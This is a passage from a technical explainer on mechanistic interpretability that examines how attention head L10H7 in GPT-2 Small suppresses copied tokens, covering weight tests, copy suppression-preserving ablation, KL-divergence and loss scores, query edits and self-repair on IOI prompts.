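The median rank of 64 in the same comparison, with the raw embedding as the query and the effective embedding as the key, is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 stores the same weights for its embedding and its unembedding. The difference probably comes from TransformerLens, the library McDougall and colleagues used, which rewrites a model's weights into a simpler equivalent form before analysis. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) explains that this rewriting affects the two matrices differently. Only the unembedding has a normalization step before it, and the library folds that step's learned scale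 into W_U, so the two matrices are no longer the same in the tests. If that is the cause, L10H7's queries fit the directions that determine the logits and not simply the stored word vectors, as copy suppression would require.

### Function words

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, such as " of", " that", " their", " the", " in" and " to". To look beyond these extreme cases, McDougall and colleagues sampled from a list of 3,724 exceptions. The other 92.59% of the vocabulary counts as suppressed, so the list must use a looser cut-off than the bottom ten. The sample included " plainly", " utterly", " enhance" and " Before", but few nouns.

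These exceptions make sense if the head's function is to correct copying. A text that mentions Beijing once is much more likely than other texts to mention it again, so copying "Beijing" in earlier layers helps prediction. One "the" gives very little information about where the next will appear, so there is no copied prediction for the head to correct.

But part of the pattern may come from how the test ranks tokens. Function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token in GPT-2 Small. A token's logit change is the dot product of the head's output with that token's unembedding vector, so a short vector gives a small change even if the head writes in exactly the opposite direction. Tokens with longer vectors can then easily rank below the function word. A test that compared only directions would show how much of the exception remains.

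The short vectors also fit two other explanations that McDougall and colleagues consider for heads of this kind. One is that the heads reduce overconfidence, which may be less of a problem for function words if the model already predicts them with less confidence. The other is that the heads cancel the tendency of a shared embedding matrix to predict the current token again, which is weak for tokens with short vectors. The exceptions therefore don't help to choose between the three explanations.

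### Plurals, capitals and other forms of a word

L10H7 often suppresses another form of the attended word more than the word itself. In 42.00% of the pairs of positions that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed one. In 90% of those pairs, or about 38% of all pairs, the most suppressed token was related to the attended one.

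The description suggests that these are the same pairs as in the OpenWebText check. If so, the attended token was itself the most suppressed in about 36% of them (78.24% − 42.00%). The attended token or a related token was the most suppressed in roughly three quarters of the pairs.

McDougall and colleagues count two tokens as related if they differ in capitalization, in a leading space, or in being singular or plural, if they share a root (as "drive" and "driving" do), or if one is a fragment of the other that arises from the way GPT-2 cuts up text. Their examples include these:

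| Attended token | Copied prediction | Actual next token | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| " prisons" | " prison" | "-" | Plural |
| "VR" | " VR" | " reality" | Leading space |
| "keley" | " Berkeley" | " California" | Fragment |
| " Wrap" | " wrapping" | " sealing" | Verb form and capital |

The fragment arises because GPT-2 has a single token for " Berkeley" with a space before it, but splits "Berkeley" without the space into "Ber" and "keley".

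They call this semantic copy suppression. The name is slightly too broad because the listed relations all concern the form of a word, so a head that attended to "love" and suppressed "affection" would not count.

Like every head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 reads and writes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so it can't treat 50,257 tokens independently, and some spillover between similar tokens is unavoidable. But similarity alone doesn't explain the result. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the related token that the head suppressed most was 0.520. If the head wrote the exact negative of the attended token's unembedding direction, it would suppress a related token with a vector of the same length only about half as much as the attended token. In these cases it suppressed the related token more, so it must be writing something beyond that negative.

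A column can fail the OV test because the head does nothing to the attended token, as with " of", or because the head lowers that token but lowers more than ten related and neighbouring tokens even further. Only the first kind of failure is evidence against L10H7 suppressing copying.

### Idealized and real inputs

Both tests use inputs that the head never receives. When GPT-2 Small processes a text, the vector that reaches L10H7 contains the outputs of 120 attention heads and ten MLP layers. At the position of "Beijing", it may carry information about the previous sentence as well as the token itself. At the current position, it usually favours several next tokens at once and also contains much that isn't a prediction.

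On the output side, the OpenWebText check partly closes this gap because it starts from the vectors that the head actually moved. The QK test has no similar check to support it. For a fixed key, and apart from normalization, each part of the query adds its own term to the attention score. The term from the predicted token's unembedding direction can favour the right word in 95.72% of rows and still be small next to the others, and the weights alone don't determine how large each part of the query is in practice. When McDougall and colleagues later kept only the components of real queries and keys along the idealized directions, the head often lost much of its attention to the relevant tokens.

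*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) takes its directions from a model's activations instead of assuming them. In the IOI circuit, it identifies a component that suppresses certain names. An S-inhibition head promotes this component, and both the name movers and the negative name movers take it as input. If that is right, L10H7's query on these prompts contains a signal about which name to avoid as well as the predicted name, and the QK test leaves that signal out.

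Like the negative copy score, both tests rank effects without measuring their size, and they don't show how often the conditions for those effects occur. To find out how much the head matters, McDougall and colleagues had to run the model on ordinary text. An ablation that kept only the two tested behaviours preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect there.

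## Ablation on ordinary text: how much of the head is copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, removed all or part of L10H7's output, and measured how the predictions changed. They call each next-token prediction a completion. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A head is useful on average if removing it raises the average loss.

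### Where the head helps most

McDougall and colleagues started with the completions where mean-ablating L10H7 raised the loss most. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect across the dataset. They sampled from this 5% and checked each completion against three conditions, one for each step of copy suppression:

1. Prior copying. At the input to L10H7, the logit lens gives ten most likely next tokens, and at least one of them has already appeared in the text.
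2. Attention. The earlier occurrence of that token is among the two tokens that L10H7 attends to most.
3. Suppression. The token is among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three conditions. In one published example, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the layers before L10H7 favour a second "Adobe". The head attends to the first "Adobe" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the actual next word, "passwords". Other examples are the sentence about a university in Beijing and a text in which the earlier layers predict "cocaine" again after "cocaine and", but the next word is "alcohol".

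The conditions are fairly strict in combination, because the same token has to meet all of them, but the third adds little. About 78% of the tokens that L10H7 attends to strongly in OpenWebText meet it, so a completion that meets the second condition will often also meet the third. The first condition is more informative, since it ties the attention to a prediction. McDougall and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen completions meet the conditions, or how often other heads' completions do, so it is hard to say how far 80% is above the ordinary rate.

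The sample also contains only completions where the head is very useful, so we can't tell from it what L10H7 does in the other 95%, which account for the other half of the benefit, or in the cases where the head makes the prediction worse. The choice of head is less of a concern, because Wang and colleagues had already picked it out on IOI sentences and OpenWebText was a fresh test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. It ranks heads on one set of prompts, then requires the effect to have the same sign on a separate set.

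### The direct path and the indirect paths

McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7's direct path to the logits separately from its indirect paths, which run through the attention heads in layer 11 and the MLPs in layers 10 and 11. To ablate the direct path, they replaced the head's output with its mean where it enters the logits, while later components received the real output. To ablate the indirect paths, they did the reverse.

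| Paths ablated | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.0102 |
| Indirect paths | 0.0016 |

The intact model's loss on this text is about 3.03. An increase of 0.0102 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 1%. This is a small change, but L10H7 is one of 144 heads and has very little effect on most completions.

The direct path has more than six times the effect of the indirect paths, so McDougall and colleagues limited the rest of their analysis to it. The direct path is also much easier to analyze, because its effect splits into one linear contribution per attended token. Explaining the indirect paths would also require explaining how two MLP layers and twelve more heads respond.

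These figures are averages, so indirect effects that help on some completions and hurt on others could be larger than 0.0016 suggests. Up to half of the indirect effect runs through L11H10, the other negative head. A footnote in the paper gives direct effects above 0.05 for ten of the twelve heads in layer 10, including L10H7. That can't be the same quantity as 0.0102, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The footnote's figure may be the average size of the change regardless of its direction.

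### Copy suppression-preserving ablation

Ordinary ablation measures how much a head affects the model's predictions. To measure how much of that effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and checked how close the predictions stayed to the originals. They call this copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

At position D, where the model makes its prediction, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each source token S. CSPA edits these vectors one at a time:

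1. Apply the logit lens at D, just before L10H7, to get the probability of each token that appears in the text so far.
2. Keep the vectors from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probabilities. Replace all the other vectors with their means. This is the QK part of the ablation.
3. Project each remaining vector onto W_U[S], the unembedding direction of its own source token, and discard the rest of the vector.
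4. Discard the projection too if it is positive, since it would then raise the token's logit. Steps 3 and 4 are the OV part.
5. Use the result as the head's direct contribution to the logits, and compute the new probabilities.

In "All's fair in love and", L10H7 moves a vector from "love", and CSPA keeps only the part of that vector that lowers the logit of "love". If the head also raised the logit of "war" by writing along some other direction, CSPA would delete that contribution.

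To score the result, McDougall and colleagues compared the model's original probabilities, π, with its probabilities after each ablation. They averaged the KL divergence over OpenWebText:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average of D(π‖π_CSPA), and D_MA is the same average when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its mean. The score is 100% if CSPA leaves every prediction unchanged, 0% if it changes predictions as much, on average, as mean-ablating the direct contribution, and negative if it changes them more.

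For example, when the three-token model from the weight tests runs on the text "love and", the head attends to "love" with weight 0.62 and to "and" with weight 0.38. The vector from "love" is (−0.62, 0) and the vector from "and" is (−0.19, 0.19). Suppose the rest of the model contributes (2, 1), the head's mean output is zero, and σ is 1. Because there are only two source tokens, we let the filter keep just the one with the higher predicted probability, which is "love". The vector from "love" already points directly opposite the unembedding direction of "love", so CSPA keeps all of it.

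| Version | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Probability of "love" | Probability of "war" | KL divergence from intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.19 | 1.19 | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 2.00 | 1.00 | 73% | 27% | 0.124 |
| CSPA | 1.38 | 1.00 | 59% | 40% | 0.018 |

The effect explained is 1 − 0.018/0.124, or about 86%.

### Results

For L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, CSPA explained 76.9% of the effect. McDougall and colleagues also ran its two parts separately.

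| Ablation | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK part only | 95.2% |
| OV part only | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

Replacing the vectors from 95% of the source tokens removes only 4.8% of L10H7's direct effect, so nearly all of the effect comes from tokens that the model was comparatively likely to predict. This is good evidence that the head's attention is related to prediction. But at the 600th token of a text, the filter keeps 30 source tokens, many of which may have only a small predicted probability. The filter also selects by rank, so it always keeps some tokens, even when the model isn't about to copy any.

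The OV part of the ablation causes most of the loss. It removes 18.9% of the head's effect by itself, so L10H7 must write more than the negative of each attended token's unembedding direction. Some of the missing effect is probably still suppression of a copied word. McDougall and colleagues describe the ablation as keeping only the attended token's direction. When L10H7 attends to " prisons" and lowers " prison", CSPA therefore preserves only as much of the suppression as the two tokens' directions share.

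McDougall and colleagues claim that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9% of the head's role. "At least" is reasonable for related words, but the generous filter raises the figure because CSPA also preserves suppression of words that the model hardly predicted, which isn't copy suppression by their own definition. The 76.9% is therefore not a strict lower bound.

CSPA works best where the head has the most influence. McDougall and colleagues divided the completions into 100 groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed the predictions. In the top group, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect. The overall score of 76.9% is an average across all the groups, weighted toward those where the head matters more.

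The researchers also adjusted the method while looking at its results. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing published alongside the paper, describes how they ran a version of the ablation on OpenWebText, looked for apparent copy suppression that the ablation missed, and changed the algorithm. They repeated this until it captured everything that looked like copy suppression to them. The final score therefore isn't an independent test of a definition fixed in advance. The risk of overfitting seems modest, because the published rules are simple and have only one adjustable number, the 5% cut-off, but a different cut-off would give a different score.

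The same post says that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the behaviour of both L10H7 and L11H10, but the paper reports that figure only for L10H7.

### What a share of KL divergence measures

It is tempting to read 76.9% as meaning that copy suppression is about three quarters of what L10H7 does. The mathematics of KL divergence makes that misleading. If an ablation changes each token's logit by a small amount δ_t, the divergence is approximately

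D ≈ ½ Var(δ)

where the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by the model's original probabilities. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the change. In the three-token example, the intact head moves the logit difference between "love" and "war" by 1.0, and CSPA preserves 0.62 of that. The error is 38% of the effect, but it costs only about 14% of the score, because 0.38² ≈ 0.14.

By the same reasoning, the unexplained 23.1% for L10H7 means a typical logit error of about 48% of the head's effect, since √0.231 ≈ 0.48. The score is closer to the share of variance explained by a regression than to a share of the head's behaviour.

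For comparison, moving the head's output halfway to its mean at every position would halve every logit change and reduce the divergence to about a quarter, for a score of about 75%. CSPA's result is more meaningful because CSPA discards most of the source tokens and keeps only one direction out of 768 for each of the rest, whereas halving the output preserves everything the head does in weakened form. Still, a score in the seventies leaves room for substantial errors in individual logits.

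### KL divergence or loss

McDougall and colleagues give several reasons for using KL divergence. A value of zero has a clear meaning, and the measure is linear in the ablated model's log-probabilities. It also counts every change a head makes to the output, good or bad, and a description of the head should cover both. Average loss instead measures how useful the head is.

They also point out a weakness of KL divergence, which gives little weight to tokens with low probability. If an ablation halves the probability of the correct token from 0.002 to 0.001 and the other probabilities rise in proportion, the loss on that completion rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. CSPA tends to miss such cases because it keeps only source tokens that are already likely under the model's predictions, and the omission barely changes the KL score. They found that when CSPA substantially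 affected only one of the two measures on a completion, it was more often the loss than the KL divergence.

To check the result, they computed the same kind of score from the loss. With L for the original loss on a completion and L_Abl for the loss after an ablation, they used two versions:

- Net effect. Average L_Abl − L over the dataset, then compare CSPA with mean ablation. CSPA recovers 82%.
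- Absolute effect. Average |L_Abl − L| instead. CSPA recovers 45%.

The two measures differ because increases and decreases in loss cancel in the net version. Suppose that removing the head changes the loss on two completions by +0.30 and −0.20, and that CSPA changes it by +0.13 and −0.12. The average net changes are 0.05 and 0.005, so CSPA recovers 90% of the head's effect. The average absolute changes are 0.25 and 0.125, so by that measure it recovers only 50%.

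Copy suppression therefore accounts for most of the head's average benefit to the model (82%), but CSPA is much less accurate at reproducing the head's effect on individual completions (45%). McDougall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the many completions where L10H7 isn't very useful. In the percentile with the most extreme changes in loss, CSPA recovers 73.3% of the absolute effect.

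The gap between 45% and 76.9% is probably also due in part to how the two measures scale. The absolute change in loss grows roughly in proportion to the logit error, while KL divergence grows with its square. An error of 48% would leave about 52% recovered on a proportional scale, not far from the reported 45%. This comparison is rough, because the loss depends only on the correct token and an average of absolute values treats outliers differently from an average of squares.

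The 82% figure is the most relevant to what L10H7 contributes to GPT-2 Small's performance, while the 45% figure is more informative for predicting what the head will do on a particular sentence. The headline figure lies between them and is not a direct measure of either.

### The completions that L10H7 makes worse

Across completions, L10H7 increases the loss almost as often as it decreases it. This pattern, which McDougall and colleagues call surprising, isn't limited to negative heads. On a random sample of OpenWebText, most heads in layers 9 to 11 had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, were harmful on most completions, although their average effect was beneficial.

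A head that changes logits without access to the next token will often be wrong. L10H7 lowers the loss when the copied word is wrong but raises it when the copied word is right, as on IOI prompts. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) describes a similar trade-off in heads that promote factual answers by general copy suppression, since strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts.

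Removing the head's direct contribution increases the average loss by 0.0102, which is the net result of much larger increases and decreases. The suppression therefore helps overall on this kind of text, but the balance could be different on text with many more legitimate repetitions, such as lists, code or legal documents.

### Do other heads score as high?

If the score measures copy suppression specifically, heads that don't suppress copying should score much lower than L10H7. McDougall and colleagues computed the score for every head in layers 9 to 11, using two versions of the OV part. One kept only the negative projections, and the other kept both negative and positive projections. The second version preserves both copying and suppression, so a name mover could score well on it.

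L10H7 scored 76.9%, higher than any other head, but the QK and OV ablations also preserved more than 50% of the KL effect for many other heads. L10H7's score is therefore less distinctive than it would be if ordinary heads scored near zero. The other heads score this high partly because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the logit error. An ablation that preserves only about 30% of a head's logit changes has an error of 70%, which leaves about half the divergence and gives a score of about 50%. Many heads in the last layers may write partly along the unembedding directions of the words they attend to, which would be enough to pass 50%.

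*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses CSPA and its formula to measure copy suppression in individual heads. A high score in such a study needs to be compared with the scores of other heads in the same model, ideally along with a direct check that the head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. The study applies the measure elsewhere, so it doesn't independently confirm the 76.9% for L10H7.

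*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten most prominent features of each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and warned that a head with several roles may look as if it has only one. CSPA is less vulnerable to this problem than a set of striking examples. Its baseline is the head's whole direct effect, so other roles reduce the score even if nobody has identified them.

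Coding mistakes could also affect the results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct ablation with a plausible but faulty one that intervened at a different point in the layer. The effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated across heads (r = 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. The faulty version came from existing code, so this is a realistic mistake. The comparison provides no specific evidence about L10H7, but it is a good reason to want an independent implementation of CSPA.

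*Case Study*, an unsigned online assessment of the copy suppression work, fairly criticizes McDougall and colleagues for giving no confidence intervals. Without them, one can't tell how much the 76.9% figure would vary with a different sample of text. The assessment also claims that removing the head increases copying errors without generally degrading the model, and praises the head's specificity for that reason. The OpenWebText ablations don't establish this, because they measured loss and KL divergence, not copying errors.

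### What the ablation leaves unexplained

CSPA uses the attention weights that L10H7 produced. Its QK part selects which source tokens to keep but does not recompute how strongly the head attends to them. If L10H7 puts 40% of its attention on "love" in one sentence and 5% in another, CSPA copies both values and does not account for the difference. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain precisely when the head suppresses a copied word, or how strongly.

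The 95.2% for the QK part shows that the tokens that matter are usually ones the model predicts, but not that the prediction causes the attention. Some other signal could direct the head to the same words, since a word the model is about to repeat is likely to stand out in other ways. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predictions in the residual stream, the share of the KL effect they recovered fell to 25%.

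## Edited inputs: what makes the heads attend to a token

According to the copy suppression account, L10H7 attends to "Mary" because earlier layers predict "Mary". If that is right, changing the prediction should change where the head attends, even when the text stays the same.

### Replacing what the name movers send

On IOI prompts, the negative heads attend from END to "Mary" more than to the first "John". The name movers supply most of the prediction of "Mary", so McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to each negative head with activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. L10H7 receives input only from L9H6 and L9H9, because the third name mover, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H7. L11H10 receives input from all three.

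After this edit, the average attention to IO minus the attention to S1 was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The text still contained both names, with "John" repeated, and the S-inhibition heads' output still reached the negative heads directly. If the negative heads could identify the non-repeated name without the name movers, they should still have attended to it more. The small differences are strong evidence that the name movers drive the difference in attention between the two names. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the name movers entirely control the negative heads on this task, which fits L11H10 better than L10H7, where a difference of 0.08 remained.

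A difference in attention can also hide a weaker influence. If a head gives "Mary" 0.02 of its attention after the edit and "John" 0.01, the difference is only 0.01, but the head still attends to "Mary" twice as much as to "John". A difference near zero can mean that the head attends equally to both names or that it hardly attends to either, so some other signal could survive the edit and barely show in the result.

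The edit also swaps the name movers' whole output, which contains more than a prediction of "Mary". It therefore shows where the signal comes from, but not which part of the output carries it.

### Adding more of the prediction

To look at the parts separately, McDougall and colleagues changed only a negative head's query:

1. They copied the residual stream at the head's input and added a multiple of some vector to the copy.
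2. They computed the head's query from the copy, leaving its keys and everything else in the model alone.
3. They varied the multiple and recorded how the head's attention changed.

Adding more of L9H9's output raised the negative heads' attention to the correct name. So did adding more of only the part of that output along W_U[IO], or only the part perpendicular to it. These results held whether the vector was added before or after normalization.

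Since the part along W_U[IO] is enough to raise attention, the heads do respond to the prediction itself, as copy suppression requires. But they also respond to something else in L9H9's output. (Backup heads behave differently here and seem largely indifferent to the unembedding direction.)

The weights are consistent with this. McDougall and colleagues took the effective embeddings of 141 names, computed what each name mover would write when attending to each one, and used that output as the query for later heads. For both L10H7 and L11H10, and for every name mover that feeds them, the median rank of the copied name among the 141 was 1. This test uses the name mover's full output, so it can't separate the two parts either.

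### Splitting the attention score

Splitting the query-side and key-side vectors into parts splits the attention score into a sum of terms. McDougall and colleagues applied this to the difference between L10H7's scores for the two names:

Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_IO − k_S1)

Here q is the vector at END, and k_IO and k_S1 are the vectors at the positions of the two names.

In an invented example, the query and key each have two dimensions. The first query coordinate is along the direction W_U[Mary], and the first key coordinate is along the direction of the effective embedding. The example uses q = (2, 3), k_IO − k_S1 = (1, 1), and a matrix W_QK with rows (1.0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1).

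| Part of the query | With the key part along the effective embedding | With the rest of the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along W_U[Mary]: (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Perpendicular: (0, 3) | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Whole query | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

If these scores are already scaled for the softmax, the whole query gives "Mary" about 134 times as much attention as "John" (e^4.9). Keeping only the part of the query along W_U[Mary] removes more than half of the score difference, but "Mary" still gets about 9 times as much attention as "John" (e^2.2).

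In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues first broke Δs down by model component. The ten largest terms all have L9H6 or L9H9 on the query side, and the strongest have the first MLP layer on the key side. This result agrees with the replacement test, and the method avoids the problem with small attention gaps because it uses scores from before the softmax. But each pair of components supplies less than a fifth of the total, so the key-side signal comes from many places.

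They then split each term as in the table. In the leading terms, which pair a name mover with the first MLP layer, the part of each name mover's output perpendicular to W_U[IO] contributed slightly more than the part along it. The other six of the ten largest terms all involve the perpendicular part, so the difference may be larger in the full sum.

This result counts against the simplest version of the account, in which L10H7 reads only the predicted token's unembedding direction. But that direction, W_U[IO], is still clearly important, because it supplies nearly half of the leading terms despite being one direction out of 768.

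Some of the perpendicular part could also be a prediction. L10H7 treats related forms of a word, such as " Mary" and "Mary", similarly, but their unembedding directions overlap only partly. The average cosine similarity for such pairs on OpenWebText is 0.52. At that similarity, a unit vector that predicts "Mary" has a component of 0.52 along W_U[" Mary"] and 0.85 perpendicular to it, so the split would count most of that prediction as something else.

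### Idealized keys and queries on ordinary text

The QK weight test assumed that a key contains only its token's effective embedding and a query only an unembedding direction. McDougall and colleagues checked these assumptions on OpenWebText, using the 5% of completions where L10H7 was most useful. In each completion, they took the two tokens the head attended to most, excluding the start-of-text marker. These tokens received 0.21 of the head's attention on average.

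They first kept only the component of each key along the token's effective embedding. The median change in attention was −0.09, and for a quarter of the tokens attention fell by 0.19 or more. For a token that starts at 0.21, a drop of 0.09 roughly halves the odds of attending to it. The effective embedding therefore captures only part of what the head responds to on the key side.

To get a fuller description of the token, they ran the model with each position able to attend only to itself and the start marker, and took the residual stream just before L10H7. This vector includes everything the first ten layers compute about a token without its context. When they projected the keys onto it instead, the median change shrank to −0.06. So roughly a third of the typical loss came from stopping at the first MLP layer, and the rest probably reflects information about the surrounding text.

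On the query side, the researchers kept only the part of the input along the attended token's unembedding direction. They report large losses of attention in many cases but give no median. They then kept only the perpendicular part and compared the two losses for each prompt. When one edit caused a large loss, the other tended to as well.

McDougall and colleagues infer that L10H7 is unlikely to have a fundamentally different reason for attending to these tokens. If it had one, there should be many cases where keeping only the perpendicular part preserves the attention and keeping only the unembedding direction destroys it, but they found few. This shortage is stronger evidence than the correlation, because a token that receives a lot of attention can lose more of it under either projection. However, the sample contains only completions where the head was very useful, so L10H7 may attend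 for other reasons elsewhere.

### Attention computed from predictions alone

The projections measure lost attention. To see how much this loss affects the model's output, McDougall and colleagues recomputed L10H7's attention pattern. For each token T in the text, they calculated the score from the part of the residual stream along W_U[T] and discarded the rest of the query. They left the keys and the head's OV circuit intact, so any change in the output came from the missing query information.

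This recovered only 25% of the KL effect, which implies a typical logit error of about 87% of the head's effect (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). The QK part of CSPA had scored 95.2% with the real attention weights, so the strength of each prediction along one direction is a poor predictor of how much attention the token gets.

Many of the worst failures involved proper nouns and similar words that the real head suppressed and the recomputed version missed. McDougall and colleagues made two changes:

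- For each token, they projected the query onto the space spanned by the unembedding directions of all its related forms, such as plurals and capitalized versions.
- They multiplied each score by a learned scale and added a learned bias, with separate values for every token in the vocabulary.

The share recovered rose to 61%. The scales and biases were fitted on separate text from the test text, so the improvement is not simply overfitting. But it is unclear how much of the improvement supports copy suppression. The related forms are consistent with the hypothesis because they are still predictions. A learned bias, however, raises or lowers a token's score whether or not the model predicts that token. With two values for each of 50,257 tokens, the fit could capture a general tendency of L10H7 to attend more to names. The 61% covers both changes together, so we can't tell which contributed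 more.

Even the improved version made large errors in 57 of 6,000 completions, where the KL divergence from the original model was at least 0.1. In 39 of those 57, L10H7 attended most to a capitalized word. McDougall and colleagues say the missing 39% shows that the head has other important functions, but they also suggest that these worst cases are copy suppression that their projection failed to detect.

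They support that suggestion by noting that 39 out of 57 is far above the rate of capitalized words in ordinary text. A better comparison would be how often L10H7 attends most to a capitalized word across all completions. If it does so about two thirds of the time there too, the rate among the failures is not unusual.

### Candidates for the missing signal

McDougall and colleagues say they are not sure what the perpendicular component represents. It comes from the same name movers that write the prediction, which limits what it could be on IOI prompts but doesn't identify it.

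One possible influence on what the negative heads attend to is the signal about which name to avoid. *Weights Read and Write Features* traces this signal from the S-inhibition head L8H6 to the negative heads' queries. The published weight edit removed a pair of components inside L8H6 and suppressed L8H6's own attention pattern, so it doesn't test whether the signal changes what L10H7 attends to.

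The replacement test limits how much this direct route can explain, because the negative heads lost nearly all of their preference even though the test left L8H6's output in place. L8H6 is also absent from the query side of the ten largest terms in L10H7's score difference. The S-inhibition heads matter because they steer the name movers, but most of their influence on L10H7 probably comes through the name movers' output. A weaker direct contribution could still account for some of the remaining gap of 0.08.

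The failures on capitalized words suggest that L10H7 might also respond to names as a class. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes a direction in the QK matrix of the name mover L9H6 that gives high scores to named entities and places and low scores to verbs and function words. If L10H7 has a similar direction, it could attend strongly to a proper noun that the model predicts only moderately. That would fit the failures, but it is a guess based on a different head.

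Researchers now have better tools for finding out what makes a head attend to a token. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) described attention as still mostly not understood at the level of subspaces. It split attention scores into products of learned query and key features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead split the weights, writing a head's QK matrix as a sum of interactions between small pieces of its query and key matrices.

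*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) takes the approach closest to the problem here. A head's QK matrix in GPT-2 Small has a rank of at most 64, so singular value decomposition splits it into 64 pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key in each pair. The attention score is the sum of 64 terms, one per pair. When a head attends strongly to one token on IOI prompts, 20 or fewer terms usually account for the score, and often two or three are enough. L8H6 repeatedly uses about six.

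Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head writes along the directions that a later head uses. Subtracting that part of an earlier head's output usually lowered the logit difference between the names, and adding more of it raised the difference. These edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, so the method can isolate small signals that affect the model's output.

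Franco and Crovella's trace starts at the three name movers and works backwards, so it can't include L10H7 or L11H10, which come too late to affect any of them. The same calculation could start at L10H7, by finding the query directions it uses when it attends to "Mary" and then measuring how much of L9H9's output along those directions also lies along W_U[Mary]. On ordinary text, the procedure would need a looser threshold, because Franco and Crovella trace a head only when it puts more than 50% of its attention on one token, and the tokens L10H7 attended to most received an average of 21%.

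A later paper in this line of work, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), isolates the signals behind a single attention decision and reports that many of them can be described briefly in plain language. Such a description of L10H7's perpendicular component would show whether the head reads another form of the prediction or something other than a prediction.

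## Knocking out earlier heads: self-repair

The name movers' output draws the negative heads' attention to "Mary", so removing the name movers should change the negative heads too. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022, before copy suppression was named. To check whether their search had missed any name movers, they mean-ablated the three known ones (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) at once. GPT-2 Small's logit difference in favor of "Mary" fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

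They then repeated the path patching search with the name movers still ablated. One negative head now subtracted less from the logit difference, and the other, L10H7, added to it. Several heads that had made small positive contributions in the intact model were now the main contributors.

### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. They excluded heads that already had a role in the circuit, such as the S-inhibition heads, and required an effect on the logit difference above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, the eight behave in several different ways:

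- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 attend and write much like the name movers.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises its logit.
- L9H7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix says it writes negatively.

For L9H7, the appendix's description fits better with a head that helps the right answer, since lowering "John" widens the gap between the names.

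Two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7, can't be responding to the knockout. Heads in the same layer read the same input, so removing L9H6 and L9H9 doesn't change their output, and neither does removing L10H0, which is a layer later. Their measured effect can grow only if later MLP layers or the final normalization respond. The 2% threshold selects heads with a large effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect grew.

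### How copy suppression offsets the loss

Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is much weaker at the negative heads' input, so these heads attend less to "Mary" and mostly stop lowering its logit. The logit difference loses the name movers' contribution but regains much of what the negative heads had been subtracting.

This alone would raise a negative head's contribution to about zero, but L10H7's rose above zero. One possible reason is that "John" appears twice. A head that attended equally to the three name positions would lower "John" twice as much as "Mary", which favours "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

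McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the compensation comes from the negative heads. For each component c after the name movers, they computed its direct contribution to the logit difference before the knockout, x_c, and after it, y_c. The component's share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later components. In the invented example below, the name movers contribute 4.2 to the logit difference and everything before them contributes 1.0.

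| Later component | Before (x) | After (y) | Change | Share of self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First negative head | −1.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 30% |
| Second negative head | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 10% |
| First backup head | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 | 30% |
| Second backup head | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 20% |
| MLP layers | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 10% |
| Sum | −1.6 | +2.4 | +4.0 | 100% |

The knockout removes 4.2 from the logit difference, but later components add back 4.0, so it falls only from 3.6 to 3.4. The two negative heads account for 40% of the amount added back. If they had kept subtracting 2.5, the logit difference would have fallen to 1.8.

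In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the self-repair on IOI prompts. Under the formula, this figure also depends on what every other component does. If the MLP layers in the example had lost 1.6 instead of gaining 0.4, the total change would be 2.0 and the negative heads' share would be 80%, even though their own change would be the same. The share also doesn't show how much of the original loss the model recovered.

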